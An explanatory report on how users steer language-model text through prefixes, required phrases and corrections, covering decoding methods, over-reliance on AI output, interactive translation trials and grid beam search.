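# Steering a language model's text as it is written: what user-supplied phrases and corrections do for accuracy and trust

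## How a language model writes, and where a user can step in

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly calculating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Chatbots, translation tools and coding assistants run on such models. Users can steer a model's text by supplying words that shape what it writes, such as an opening phrase, a list of keywords, a corrected word in a half-finished translation, or a message sent while the model is still working. They usually do this to remove mistakes or bring the text closer to what they meant. Whether the result is more accurate depends partly on how the system works and partly on how well the user can tell correct text from incorrect text.

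### One token at a time

The unit that a model produces is a token, which is a word or part of a word. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the size of a typical vocabulary at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. At every step the model takes the text so far and gives each token in that vocabulary a probability, written

P(next token | text so far),

where the bar means "given". The network first computes a raw score for each token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end.

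Suppose a model is writing a notice about a clinic that will open on Monday, and the text so far is "The clinic will". The probabilities below are made up, and each word counts as one token.

| Text so far | Possible next words |
|---|---|
| The clinic will | close 0.5, open 0.4, move 0.1 |
| The clinic will close | early 0.4, on 0.3, for 0.3 |
| The clinic will open | on 0.9, late 0.1 |
| The clinic will move | to 0.8, on 0.2 |

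If the model picks words in proportion to these numbers, half of its notices will announce a closure. If the user fixes the next word as "open", the 0.5 probability of "close" no longer applies. The chance that the following word is "early" falls from 20% (0.5 × 0.4) to zero, and the chance that it is "on" rises from 53%, summed over all three branches, to 90%. The probabilities at every later position also change, because each is conditional on a text that contains "open". One word can therefore change the date, the reason given and the advice to patients.

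A word influences only the words that come after it. If the notice had begun "After the flood, the clinic will", fixing "open" would leave "the flood" in the text, even if there had been no flood. To correct an earlier word, the system has to go back and rewrite from that word onward.

The calculation also treats a user's word the same way as one of the model's own. If a user wrongly fixes the word "close" in place, the model will write a fluent notice about a closure. A capable model with the source document in its input may still return to the facts, but the formula doesn't require it to. Aboulalaâ notes that, in general, a high probability means a text is typical of the language, not that it is correct.

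### From probabilities to text

At each step the model outputs a list of token probabilities, and a separate procedure, called decoding, chooses a token from the list. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. With the toy numbers, it writes "close early", which has probability 0.20, even though "open on" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, because "open" is less probable than "close" as the first token. Greedy decoding also tends to produce flat text that falls into loops. It is still common, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that standard interfaces to language models offer it.

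Sampling picks the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a piece for each token, with each piece as long as its token's probability. "Close" takes up half the line and "move" a tenth, so "move" will be picked about one time in ten. Most systems adjust the probabilities before sampling. A setting called temperature either makes likely tokens even likelier or evens out the probabilities, and nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens by keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. Even if implausible tokens together hold only 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on it.

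Because a language model samples its words, the same request gives a different text on each run. When a user changes a word and the rest comes out better, part of the improvement may be due to chance. A fair test of a correction compares the corrected run with a fresh run that had no correction.

Beam search is a compromise between greedy choice and checking every possible text. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam width, and extends all of them at each step. With a width of two, the toy search first keeps "close" (0.5) and "open" (0.4) and discards "move". It then extends both, compares the five resulting pairs, and keeps "open on" (0.36), which now ranks first, and "close early" (0.20). In practice the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. The work grows in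 proportion to the beam width. Beam search can still miss the most probable text, because a discarded word such as "move" might have led to an excellent continuation three words later.

Beam search suits translation and speech recognition, where the input largely determines the output. Aboulalaâ reports that chat and creative systems had largely abandoned it by 2026, because the most probable long text is usually dull. Beam search is useful for steering because it keeps several candidate texts at once and can track which ones meet a user's requirements. Grid beam search uses this to force chosen phrases into the output.

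A requirement that the decoding procedure enforces in this way is a hard constraint, so the output must contain the phrase. Asking for the phrase in the prompt is a soft constraint, which the model may fail to follow. Wang and colleagues point out that even small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's performance considerably.

In this report, "steering" means only steering by text. The user supplies or changes words, and the system passes them to the model or enforces them in decoding, leaving the network's internals as they were. The word has a second meaning in AI research. Wang and colleagues sort the ways of controlling a finished model into prompting, decoding, and manipulating the model's internal state. The last of these includes steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that engineers add to the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing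 an answer) to push its text towards, say, a cheerful tone.

### Five ways to take part

Users interact with a language model through a larger system, which *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) divides into three parts: the model, the interface, and the program logic that builds the prompt, calls the model and displays the output. The program logic determines how much a user's input affects the text. For example, two products might have identical boxes for typing a keyword, but one might force the model to use the keyword while the other only adds a request to the prompt.

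The standard classification of these arrangements comes from Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*. They searched for papers on people generating text with AI help, found 692, and narrowed these to 70 published from 2011 onwards. From those papers, they identified five kinds of interaction. The last column of the table shows when each one happens relative to generation.

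| Interaction | What the user does | Who starts | Does the model update its text in response? | When the user steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding model output | Sets keywords, length, style, or which parts of a source to use | User | No | Before |
| Selecting or rating output | Picks or scores one of several finished candidates | Model | No | After |
| Post-editing | Changes a finished draft by hand | Model | No | After |
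| Interactive editing | Changes part of a draft, after which the model rewrites or continues the rest | Model | Yes | During |
| Writing with model assistance | Writes, and takes or ignores suggestions along the way | User | Yes | During |

The boundaries between these categories are less sharp than they look in a table. A person who guides a model, dislikes the result and adjusts the keywords has in effect started to iterate. The classification also predates reasoning models and coding agents that work for minutes or hours on one request. Sending such a system a new instruction halfway through is closest to interactive editing, except that the user adds information and doesn't have to edit the draft.

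Cheng and colleagues then interviewed 16 people who had tried a mock-up of each interaction. The researchers had written all the "AI" text themselves, so the interviews provide no evidence about errors, but they show what people expect from different kinds of control. Guidance by sliders and highlighting made several participants feel that they understood the system and could trust it, though one objected that after the final step "you're stuck with it". People liked post-editing because it gave them control over the final text. As the clinic example would predict, interactive editing worried them. One participant explained that with "just one different word, it's going to change the entire thing". Others feared that new machine text would undo their earlier edits or give them more to check.

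Users who can change a text are evidently not always willing to do so. Some participants doubted their own corrections. One described the machine's summary as an authority that most people would go along with, and another hesitated to edit heavily because it felt like going against the AI.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is a user's belief that the system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is whether the user accepts, changes or rejects the output. Accuracy is whether what the text states is right, and the accuracy that counts is that of the final version, after the user has finished with it.

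Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and argue against using the first of these, trust, as a stand-in for the others. Trust is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but the score does not show whether people follow the system in the right cases. People also rely on systems for reasons that have little to do with trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention saving time and reducing workload. For example, a tired translator close to a deadline may accept a draft that she does not much believe in.

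Knowing how often people follow a system is not enough to tell how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with yes-or-no decisions. An AI is right in two cases out of three, and a person follows it in two of the three. The person's final accuracy is 100% if they overrule the AI's one wrong answer, but 33.3% if they overrule a right one, even though they follow the AI equally often either way.

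What matters is which outputs the user accepts, and a small table gives the terms:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: the user discards or spoils good text |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error stays | Appropriate rejection, which helps only if the replacement is right |

The condition in the last cell is easy to overlook. Rejecting a wrong answer in a yes-or-no task leaves only the right one, but a text can be wrong in many ways, and a user may replace one mistaken date with another.

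*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting it only when a person first decides correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. This definition isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires a record of the person's first decision. Someone watching a summary appear on the screen usually hasn't written their own, so the broader definition, accepting wrong output, is more practical for steered text.

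In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot whose first answer was right for half the questions. Participants could also search the web or consult other AI tools. Those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out across all questions. The researchers measured trust after the task and did not manipulate it, so this is a correlation. It is still a good reason not to judge a rise in trust as good or bad before knowing how often the system errs.

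Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the classic definition, by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when a doctor signs a drafted letter that leaves out an allergy. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction or alert, as when a doctor copies a wrong dose from the draft.

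Both occurred in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alert behaviour raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Some people interviewed by Cheng and colleagues were reluctant to edit even though they had full power to do so, which suggests that awareness and a stop button may not be enough.

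### When correction helps

A short calculation brings these ideas together. Suppose a model produces many outputs, each either right or wrong, and a share e of them is wrong. A user goes through them, fixes a share d of the wrong ones and spoils a share f of the right ones. The errors that survive are e(1 − d). The new errors are (1 − e)f, since only right outputs can be spoiled. The final error rate is therefore

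e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Subtract the original rate e, and what remains is (1 − e)f − e·d. Correction lowers the error rate only if this is negative, that is, if

e·d > (1 − e)·f.

A user's changes improve accuracy only if they fix more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones. A good model produces far more right outputs than wrong ones, so spoiling a small share of the right ones can outweigh fixing a large share of the wrong ones.

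A hypothetical user might fix half of all errors (d = 0.5) and spoil one in twenty correct outputs (f = 0.05). These numbers do not come from any experiment.

| | Model errs on 20% | Model errs on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Errors the user fixes | 100 | 10 |
| Right outputs the user spoils | 40 | 49 |
| Wrong outputs afterwards | 140 | 59 |
| Final error rate | 0.14 | 0.059 |

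The user's corrections reduce the weaker model's errors by almost a third but, made with the same care, nearly triple the stronger model's. Correction breaks even at an error rate of e = f/(d + f), which is about 9% here. To reduce errors when the model's error rate is 2%, this user would have to spoil no more than about one in a hundred correct outputs. As models improve, the same editing habit can therefore begin to add more errors than it removes.

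In practice, people's corrections can introduce more errors than they fix. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them AI verdicts that were right for 75% of the cars. Participants who saw only the overall verdict overturned about 44% of the wrong verdicts and about 32% of the right ones. In the formula, e·d is 0.11 and (1 − e)·f is 0.24, so the error rate rose from 25% to about 38%. At those rates, overruling the AI would reduce errors only if it were wrong on more than 42% of the cars.

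A fourth group saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation, and its error rate was lower, at about 33%. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to a greater general readiness to agree with the AI, as the group overturned fewer of the right verdicts but also fewer of the wrong ones. The participants were ordinary buyers making a yes-or-no judgement, and the study excluded professional dealers, so the figures do not apply to a translator correcting a sentence in her own language, but they do show that f can be large enough to outweigh a decent d.

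The share d has two parts, because a user has to notice an error before repairing it. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to models that revise their own answers, and separates how often a wrong answer triggers a revision from how often the revision repairs it. A human editor who notices 60% of errors and repairs five in six of those has d = 0.5. Highlighting doubtful passages would raise the first figure, and access to the source document might raise both. The share f divides in the same way, but unneeded revisions do less harm in prose than in a quiz, because a changed answer to a factual question is usually a different answer, while a reworded sentence often keeps its meaning.

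The formula counts all errors equally, although a wrong dose matters more than a wrong comma. It may be worth accepting some clumsy edits from a user who catches the few dangerous errors. The formula also assumes that outputs are independent of one another, which fits post-editing far better than steering during generation. When the user changes "close" to "open" in the clinic notice and the model rewrites the rest, the false "early" disappears without anyone spotting it, which adds to d. But a correct telephone number further down may also change, which adds to f even though the user never touched it.

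## Interactive translation: the user corrects a word and the system rewrites the rest

Machine translation was one of the first fields to let a user change a word and have the system rewrite what follows, as in the clinic example. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Montreal began building TransType, a text editor that suggested how a translation might continue as the translator typed. The usual alternative is post-editing a finished machine draft. Most research on interactive translation has measured how much work it saves, and only some trials also checked the quality of the finished translations.

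### Correcting from left to right

The standard method handles one sentence at a time. Domingo and Casacuberta (2019), in *An Interactive Machine Translation Framework for Modernizing Historical Documents*, describe a loop:

1. The system translates the source sentence and shows the result.
2. The user finds the leftmost wrong word and types the right one.
3. The system treats everything up to and including the new word as approved. This text is the prefix.
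4. The system keeps the prefix, searches for the best ending, and shows the new sentence. The user goes back to step 2 or accepts the translation.

If x is the source sentence, p the approved prefix and s a possible ending, the system looks for

best ending = argmax P(s | x, p),

where "argmax" means the s that makes the probability largest. The probability of the whole translation is P(p | x) × P(s | x, p), and the first factor is the same for every ending. The best ending therefore also gives the most probable complete translation among those that start with p. A neural translation model writes from left to right anyway, so the program only has to feed it the prefix and start the beam search where the prefix stops.

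Domingo and Casacuberta used the method to turn old Spanish into modern Spanish. In one example, the target for a line from *Don Quixote* was "Durmamos de momento los dos, y después Dios dirá" (roughly, "let us both sleep for now, and then God will say").

| Stage | Text on the screen | What the user types |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Durmamos por ahora ambos, y después Dios dirá. | de |
| After round 1 | Durmamos **de** momento ambos, y después Dios dirá. | los |
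| After round 2 | Durmamos de momento **los** dos y después Dios dirá. | a comma after "dos" |
| Final | Durmamos de momento los dos, y después Dios dirá. | nothing; the user accepts |

The user types six characters: two for "de", three for "los" and one for the comma. Making the same changes by hand would mean typing "de momento" and "los dos", which is 17 characters with spaces, and deleting the old words. The system supplies "momento" and "dos". But the comma was already in the first draft, and the system dropped it when it rewrote the ending in round 2, so the third correction only restores it.

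A neural system trained on only about 10,000 sentence pairs did much worse on the same line. Its draft began with "durdos", which is not a Spanish word. When the user replaced it with "Durmamos", the system continued with "duradas", another invented word.

Another weakness of the method is that the system treats a correction as approval of everything before it, even if the user has not read that part carefully. If a translator overlooks a wrong date and corrects a later word, the wrong date stays in the text.

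### Simulated users

Trials with translators are expensive, so many researchers use a program in place of the person. The program compares the system's draft with a reference translation, usually written earlier by a human. It replaces the first word that differs and repeats this until the two are identical. The word stroke ratio measures the user's effort as the number of words the user had to enter divided by the number of words in the final text. In the *Don Quixote* example it is 3 out of 11, or about 27%, if punctuation marks count as words.

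Domingo and Casacuberta tested the neural system on three old texts, along with a system that used the older statistical method, which builds translations from a table of phrases. The figures are word stroke ratios in per cent, and the first column shows the effort when the draft is the unchanged old text.

| Text | Old text as draft | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Bible (1637) | 63.4 | 14.8 | 28.9 |
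| *Don Quixote* | 46.5 | 39.7 | 62.3 |
| *El Conde Lucanor* (14th century) | 85.9 | 95.4 | 96.2 |

Interactive rewriting saves effort only if the system's guesses are good enough to be worth reading. The statistical system cut the effort on the Dutch Bible by three quarters. But both systems made the work harder on *El Conde Lucanor*, and the neural system also made it harder on *Don Quixote*. The researchers had no suitable training text for *El Conde Lucanor*, so they used the systems built for *Don Quixote*, which kept producing wrong endings.

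Such simulations can't test whether errors fall, because the simulated user always produces a perfect text by fixing every error (d = 1 in the earlier formula) and spoiling nothing (f = 0). They make interactive translation look easier than it is by leaving out the time a user needs to read each new ending. But they also make it look harder by counting an acceptable synonym as a mistake whenever the reference uses another word.

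### Letting the user work in any order

Working strictly from left to right is awkward for a translator who wants to settle a difficult term first, and a correction can cause the system to change later text that was already right. Several systems remove this restriction.

In segment-based translation, the user approves correct stretches anywhere in the sentence and corrects a word. The system then rewrites the rest. In the *Don Quixote* example, the user could have approved ", y después Dios dirá" in the first round and kept the comma.

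TranSmart, a system from Tencent, lets the user supply words or phrases at any position and fills in the gaps. It can also complete a single word. For example, when the user types "th" between "can be used to improve" and "efficiency of manual translation", the system offers "the" (Huang, Liu and colleagues, *TranSmart*, 2021). TranSmart can treat the user's words as hard constraints, which force even spelling mistakes into the translation, or as soft ones, which Huang and colleagues say may avoid copying those mistakes.

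*QuickEdit* (Grangier and Auli, 2017) requires even less from the user, who only crosses out unwanted words. A trained network reads the source sentence and the marked draft, then writes a new translation without the crossed-out words. The paper compares it with an ordinary translation system that was also barred from using those words but did not receive the draft. It scores translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. From German to English, the first drafts scored 29.7. After the user's deletions, the ordinary system scored 34.6 and QuickEdit scored 41.3.

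These gains came from simulated users, who crossed out every word that did not appear in the reference. Those marks give the system a strong hint about the reference, and a real translator would probably mark fewer words. When only one or two words per sentence were marked, QuickEdit did slightly better than the ordinary system.

In some of the published examples, rewriting also makes a sentence worse. One draft correctly stated that modern devices give off "far less radio radiation" than earlier ones. QuickEdit changed this to "significantly fewer radio frequencies", which means something else. In another sentence, about investors who stayed calm despite the US government's inability to pay, it replaced the poor word "obscured" with "insane".

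The most cautious approach is to rewrite only the words that the user has marked and leave everything else alone. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Easy Guided Decoding in Providing Suggestions for Interactive Machine Translation*, do this with prefix-suffix guided decoding. The text before the marked span is the prefix p, the text after it is the suffix s, and the system looks for a replacement r:

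best replacement = argmax P(p, r, s | x).

This is the probability of the complete sentence, so a good replacement has to fit the words after it as well as the words before it.

It is difficult to determine when the replacement is complete, because a translation model normally stops when it produces a special end-of-sentence token, and a replacement in the middle of a sentence doesn't end with one. The program therefore adds one token at a time and, after each, attaches the suffix and scores the whole sentence, adjusting for length. It stops when five more tokens have not improved on the best score so far.

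Suppose a user marks "close" in "The clinic will close on Monday". The program might try replacing it with "open", "open again" and "open again soon", and find that "open" gives the best complete sentence. It would then try a few longer replacements before returning "open".

Generating only the marked part saves time. If a sentence has 30 tokens and the replacement has two, the program needs about seven steps (two plus five extra), while a method that regenerates the whole sentence needs 30. In tests on news translations, the new method took 63.4% less time on average than the leading method for forcing required phrases into a translation. Its suggestions were also better, scoring 10.87 BLEU points higher on one set of human-marked errors and 8.62 higher on another. On the second set it averaged 27.5 BLEU, slightly above the 27.0 of a system trained on examples of such corrections.

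Wang and colleagues also tested the method with machine-written text around the marked span, which could contain other errors, and the method still beat the older one. All of these tests were automatic, so they don't measure how often a translator would accept the suggestions. One limit of the method is that the program chooses each new token based on the source and the text to its left, and uses the suffix only to score the result. Another is that the formula doesn't rule out the marked words, so the system could suggest the same mistake again.

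In all of these systems the user has to find the errors. The system in *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation* (Lam, Schamoni and Riezler, 2019) instead points out doubtful words. Where the model spreads its probability widely over possible next words, the system asks the user to keep, delete or replace the word. It uses the answers to revise the sentence and to update the model for later sentences.

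In a simulation, a French-to-English model scored 24.7 BLEU on new text before training on user feedback. Training on keep and delete answers alone raised its score to 28.2, close to the 29.1 it reached when it learned from fully corrected sentences. Prompting users only where the model is uncertain would still miss any error that the model is confident about.

### Early trials with translators

Calculations had suggested that TransType could save translators about two thirds of their keystrokes. In the first tests with real translators, in 2000, ten people saved 45% but produced text 35% more slowly than when they typed without suggestions. The developers improved the program and tested it again with nine people in 2001, as Langlais, Loranger and Lapalme (2002) report in *Translators at work with TRANSTYPE*. These translators saved 31% of keystrokes and were 17% slower on average, or 10%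 slower if the first ten minutes, when they were still learning, are left out.

The recordings explain much of the gap between keystrokes saved and time saved. Translators took about 0.65 seconds between keystrokes but at least 1.4 seconds to read and accept a suggestion, long enough to type two letters. A very short suggestion could therefore only slow them down, yet 42% of the suggestions they accepted were shorter than four characters.

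Two translators said that TransType made them faster and a third said "maybe", but none of them had sped up. Most also felt that it harmed their translations by interrupting their thinking and tempting them to translate too literally. Langlais and colleagues did not grade the translations, so this is only the translators' impression. It is still worrying, because it suggests that the system's proposals can influence translators even when they are free to ignore them.

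A successor, TransType2, could propose the rest of a whole sentence. *TransType2* (Macklovitch, 2006) describes trials in which six professional translators at agencies in Madrid and Ottawa translated printer manuals. In the fourth round, they were 32% faster on average with suggestions than without. The researchers then discovered that many of the test sentences had also been in the system's training data. Excluding these, the gain was 20%.

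The fifth round shows how much such results depend on the baseline. Five translators each translated one text without suggestions at the start and another near the end. Four of them were faster with TransType2 than on the first text, but all five were slower with it than on the second. Practice may explain part of this difference, but the second text was also unusually easy, with short, often repeated sentences. Compared with the average of the two texts, no translator was faster with TransType2. Macklovitch still estimated a gain of 15–20% on text without repetitions, but warned that the trial was small.

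Translators worked faster with TransType2 in the fourth round, and an independent reviser found neither more nor fewer errors in the translations made with it than in those made without it.

The translators most disliked having to make the same correction repeatedly, because the system did not learn from their corrections during a session. They told the researchers that they would not use it unless this changed, even though it gave them control over each sentence.

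### Interactive translation against post-editing

TransType's trials compared suggestions with unaided typing. Once machine drafts became good enough to edit, the more useful comparison was with post-editing, and at first post-editing was faster. *Human-centered, augmented machine translation* (Briva-Iglesias, 2025) summarises a 2009 study by Philipp Koehn in which post-editing was 39% faster, but participants rated the interactive tool more highly.

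Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, recruited 16 professionals for each of two language pairs, French to English and English to German. Each translator worked on about 3,000 words of software, medical and news text, partly by post-editing and partly with an interactive system. Post-editing was faster, but interactive translation gave better quality when the machine's own translations were good. Retraining the system on the interactive corrections also reduced the editing that later drafts needed more than retraining on the post-edits did.

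In *Interactive Translation Prediction vs. Conventional Post-editing in Practice*, Sanchis-Trilles, Alabau and colleagues (2014) found that nine professionals translating news from English to Spanish could work as fast interactively as by post-editing, and with fewer keystrokes. The translators had little training with the interactive tool. The researchers told them to keep as much of the machine's text as possible, which may have limited the differences between the two methods.

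Those systems used statistical translation, and neural models then improved the suggestions. Knowles and Koehn (2016), in *Neural Interactive Translation Prediction*, compared a neural and a statistical system whose ordinary translations were equally good. The neural system predicted the translator's next word correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the statistical system, mainly because the neural system recovered better after a wrong guess.

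Two later trials with neural systems found gains in speed. The larger one tested Synslator, a translation tool from Alibaba. When a translator deletes a word and types "fo", for example, Synslator completes it to "for" and rewrites the rest of the sentence. It highlights the next words when the model gives them a high probability, and the translator can press tab to accept them. A box below the sentence shows alternative continuations.

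In *Synslator*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly divided ten translators with eight years' experience into two groups. Both groups translated the same Chinese–English computing texts, 213,976 words in all, over three weeks. One group used Synslator, and the other edited static machine drafts with the help of earlier translations and a list of terms.

| Week | Words | Post-editing, words per hour | Synslator, words per hour | Gain |
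|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,344 | 611 | 661 | 8% |
| 2 | 78,882 | 531 | 631 | 19% |
| 3 | 44,750 | 559 | 627 | 12% |
| Total | 213,976 | 568 | 643 | 13% |

The Synslator group finished in 333 hours and the other group in 376. The trial covered a lot of text for its kind but had very few translators. Each translator used only one method, so one or two fast workers in the Synslator group could account for much of the difference, and Wang and colleagues report no test of statistical significance. They also did not compare the quality of the two groups' translations, so the 13% gain is only in speed, and Synslator's users may have left more errors in the text or fewer.

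Briva-Iglesias measured speed, quality and user experience together. Eleven professional translators spent two weeks translating English legal contracts into Spanish with a commercial tool called Lilt. Each person worked with the tool's interactive suggestions switched on and with them switched off, so both methods used the same translation system. A reviewer scored the translations from 1 to 4 for fluency (how naturally they read) and adequacy (how well they kept the meaning of the source).

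| | Post-editing | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Words per hour | 1,359 | 1,579 |
| Fluency (out of 4) | 3.87 | 3.89 |
| Adequacy (out of 4) | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| User experience, first day (−3 to +3) | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| User experience, last day (−3 to +3) | 0.79 | 1.63 |

The interactive method was 16% faster than post-editing. The gain grew with practice, as interactive speed rose from about 1,300 words per hour in the first session to nearly 1,800 in the tenth. The translators got more practice with the interactive method during the study, with ten sessions compared to three of post-editing, but all of them had done post-editing before and none had used an interactive system.

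The difference in adequacy, the score closest to accuracy, was not statistically significant. The difference in fluency was significant, but at 0.02 points it was too small to matter much in practice. Lilt's unedited translations had scored 3.4 for adequacy in an earlier check, so the translators seem to have improved the text by about the same amount with either method. They worked faster with the interactive method and liked it better.

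The questionnaire measured user experience, which is not the same as trust. The translators' ratings did not correlate significantly with how fast they worked or how good their translations were, so their satisfaction with the tool was a poor guide to the quality of the text.

A related approach keeps post-editing but helps the translator find and replace doubtful words. *IntelliCAT* (2021) combines estimates of translation quality, suggested replacements and links between matching words in the source and the translation. Nine participants took 556 seconds on average to finish a document with all these aids, 688 seconds with a plain machine draft and 1,179 seconds in Microsoft Word. The trial tested the aids together, so it is unclear which of them saved the time.

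### What large language models change

The systems described so far mostly rely on models built for translation. *Segment-Based Interactive Machine Translation for Pre-trained Models* (Navarro and Casacuberta, 2024) tested two general multilingual models, mBART and mT5, which were pretrained on large collections of text. In each round, the user approved correct segments and corrected a word. mBART did about as well as a leading specialised translation model on words typed, keys pressed and mouse actions. General models can therefore support this kind of steering, but in this comparison they did not clearly save the user more work than the specialised model.

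Synslator supplements its translation model with a small language model that proposes the next four words from the English text alone. In an automatic test on computing texts, adding the language model's suggestion to those of the translation model raised the share of next words predicted correctly from 57% to 63%. However, the language model doesn't use the Chinese source, so a translator in a hurry might accept a phrase that reads well but has no basis in the original.

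With a chat model, a translator can describe a correction in the prompt instead of using a special decoding program. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) applies this to English and German software texts. The model translates a sentence, a person marks the errors, and the same model revises its translation using those marks.

This is much easier to set up than prefix-suffix guided decoding, and it works with models available only through an online service. But it is a soft constraint. A chat model may reword the whole sentence, including parts the translator had already checked, while guided decoding leaves the text outside the marked span unchanged. A simple safeguard would be to compare the two versions and highlight every change outside the marked span.

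Better models may not save translators much time either. For *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues had more than 30 professionals edit English-to-Czech translations from neural systems of differing quality. The translators made fewer changes to the output of better systems but did not reliably finish sooner. Someone still has to read the whole draft to find the errors, even when there are few. A system's BLEU score also did not reliably predict the quality of the final text.

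## Requiring chosen phrases to appear in the output

Correcting from left to right sets the start of a sentence, but users often know that a phrase must appear without knowing where, as with a drug's name or a company's official term for a product. Pasting the phrase into a finished sentence usually breaks the grammar. *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) introduced grid beam search for translation. This method finds a place for the phrase during decoding and lets the model write the rest of the sentence around it.

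### The grid

Ordinary beam search would often drop a partial text that has just added a required word, because it is less probable than the others. Grid beam search protects such texts by keeping a separate list for each number of required tokens already in place. The lists form a grid, with a column for each step and a row for each number of required tokens. Each cell holds the k most probable partial texts for that step and number, where k is the beam width.

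A partial text, which Hokamp and Liu call a hypothesis, is closed if it has begun a required phrase but not finished it. Its next token must then be the next token of the phrase. All other hypotheses are open. The program fills each cell with new hypotheses that it makes in three ways:

- **Generate:** an open hypothesis takes a token that the model rates as probable, and stays in its row.
- **Start:** an open hypothesis takes the first token of a required phrase, and moves up one row.
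- **Continue:** a closed hypothesis takes the next token of its phrase, and moves up one row.

When the program forces a token, it multiplies the hypothesis's probability by the probability the model gives that token at that point, as it does for any other token. It then keeps the k best candidates in the cell, however they were produced. Only hypotheses in the top row contain every required token, so only these may finish by producing the end-of-sentence token. The program returns the most probable finished hypothesis.

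Suppose a notice begins "The clinic" and the user requires the two-token phrase "on Monday". The grid below uses made-up probabilities and a beam width of one, so each cell keeps a single hypothesis.

| Phrase tokens in place | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (empty) | on Monday: 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | opens on Monday: 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036 | opens on Monday (end): 0.036 × 0.8 = 0.029 |
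| 1 | on: 0.02 | opens on: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | opens early on: 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 | opens early every on: 0.12 × 0.001 = 0.0001 |
| 0 | opens: 0.6 | opens early: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | opens early every: 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 | opens early every day: 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 |

In step 1, the program starts the phrase immediately, giving "The clinic on", and also lets the model write "opens". In step 3, the top cell can be filled by extending either of two hypotheses. "On Monday" already contains the whole phrase and could continue as "on Monday opens", with a probability of 0.001. "Opens on" is closed, so its next word must be "Monday". This gives "opens on Monday" a probability of 0.036, so it takes the cell. In step 4, ending the sentence after "opens on Monday" has a probability of 0.029, higher than the 0.018 for "opens early on Monday". The bottom row contains more probable texts at every step, but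 none of them is allowed to end the sentence.

The user doesn't have to tell the program where the phrase belongs. The program tries the phrase at every position and uses the model's probabilities to choose between the results. But if the required phrase is "Monday", the program puts it after "opens on" even if the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.5 there and "Monday" only 0.2.

When several phrases are required, each hypothesis records which ones it has used, so that no phrase is counted twice. Hokamp and Liu also describe how to require a split phrase such as "ask someone out". The program treats "ask" and "out" as two requirements, and allows "out" only after "ask" and at least one other token.

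### What the search costs

Grid beam search needs one row for each required token, plus the bottom row, so its work grows in proportion to the number of required tokens. The work grows much faster in an older method that Peter Anderson and colleagues developed for image captions. That method uses a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves from state to state as it reads tokens. The automaton has a separate state, with its own beam, for every combination of requirements already met, so C one-token requirements produce 2^C beams.

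*Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) avoids both kinds of growth by dividing one fixed-size beam among the rows. The table gives the largest number of partial texts each method extends at one step with a beam width of ten.

| Required words (one token each) | Grid: k(C + 1) | Automaton: k × 2^C | Dynamic beam allocation: k |
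|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 60 | 320 | 10 |
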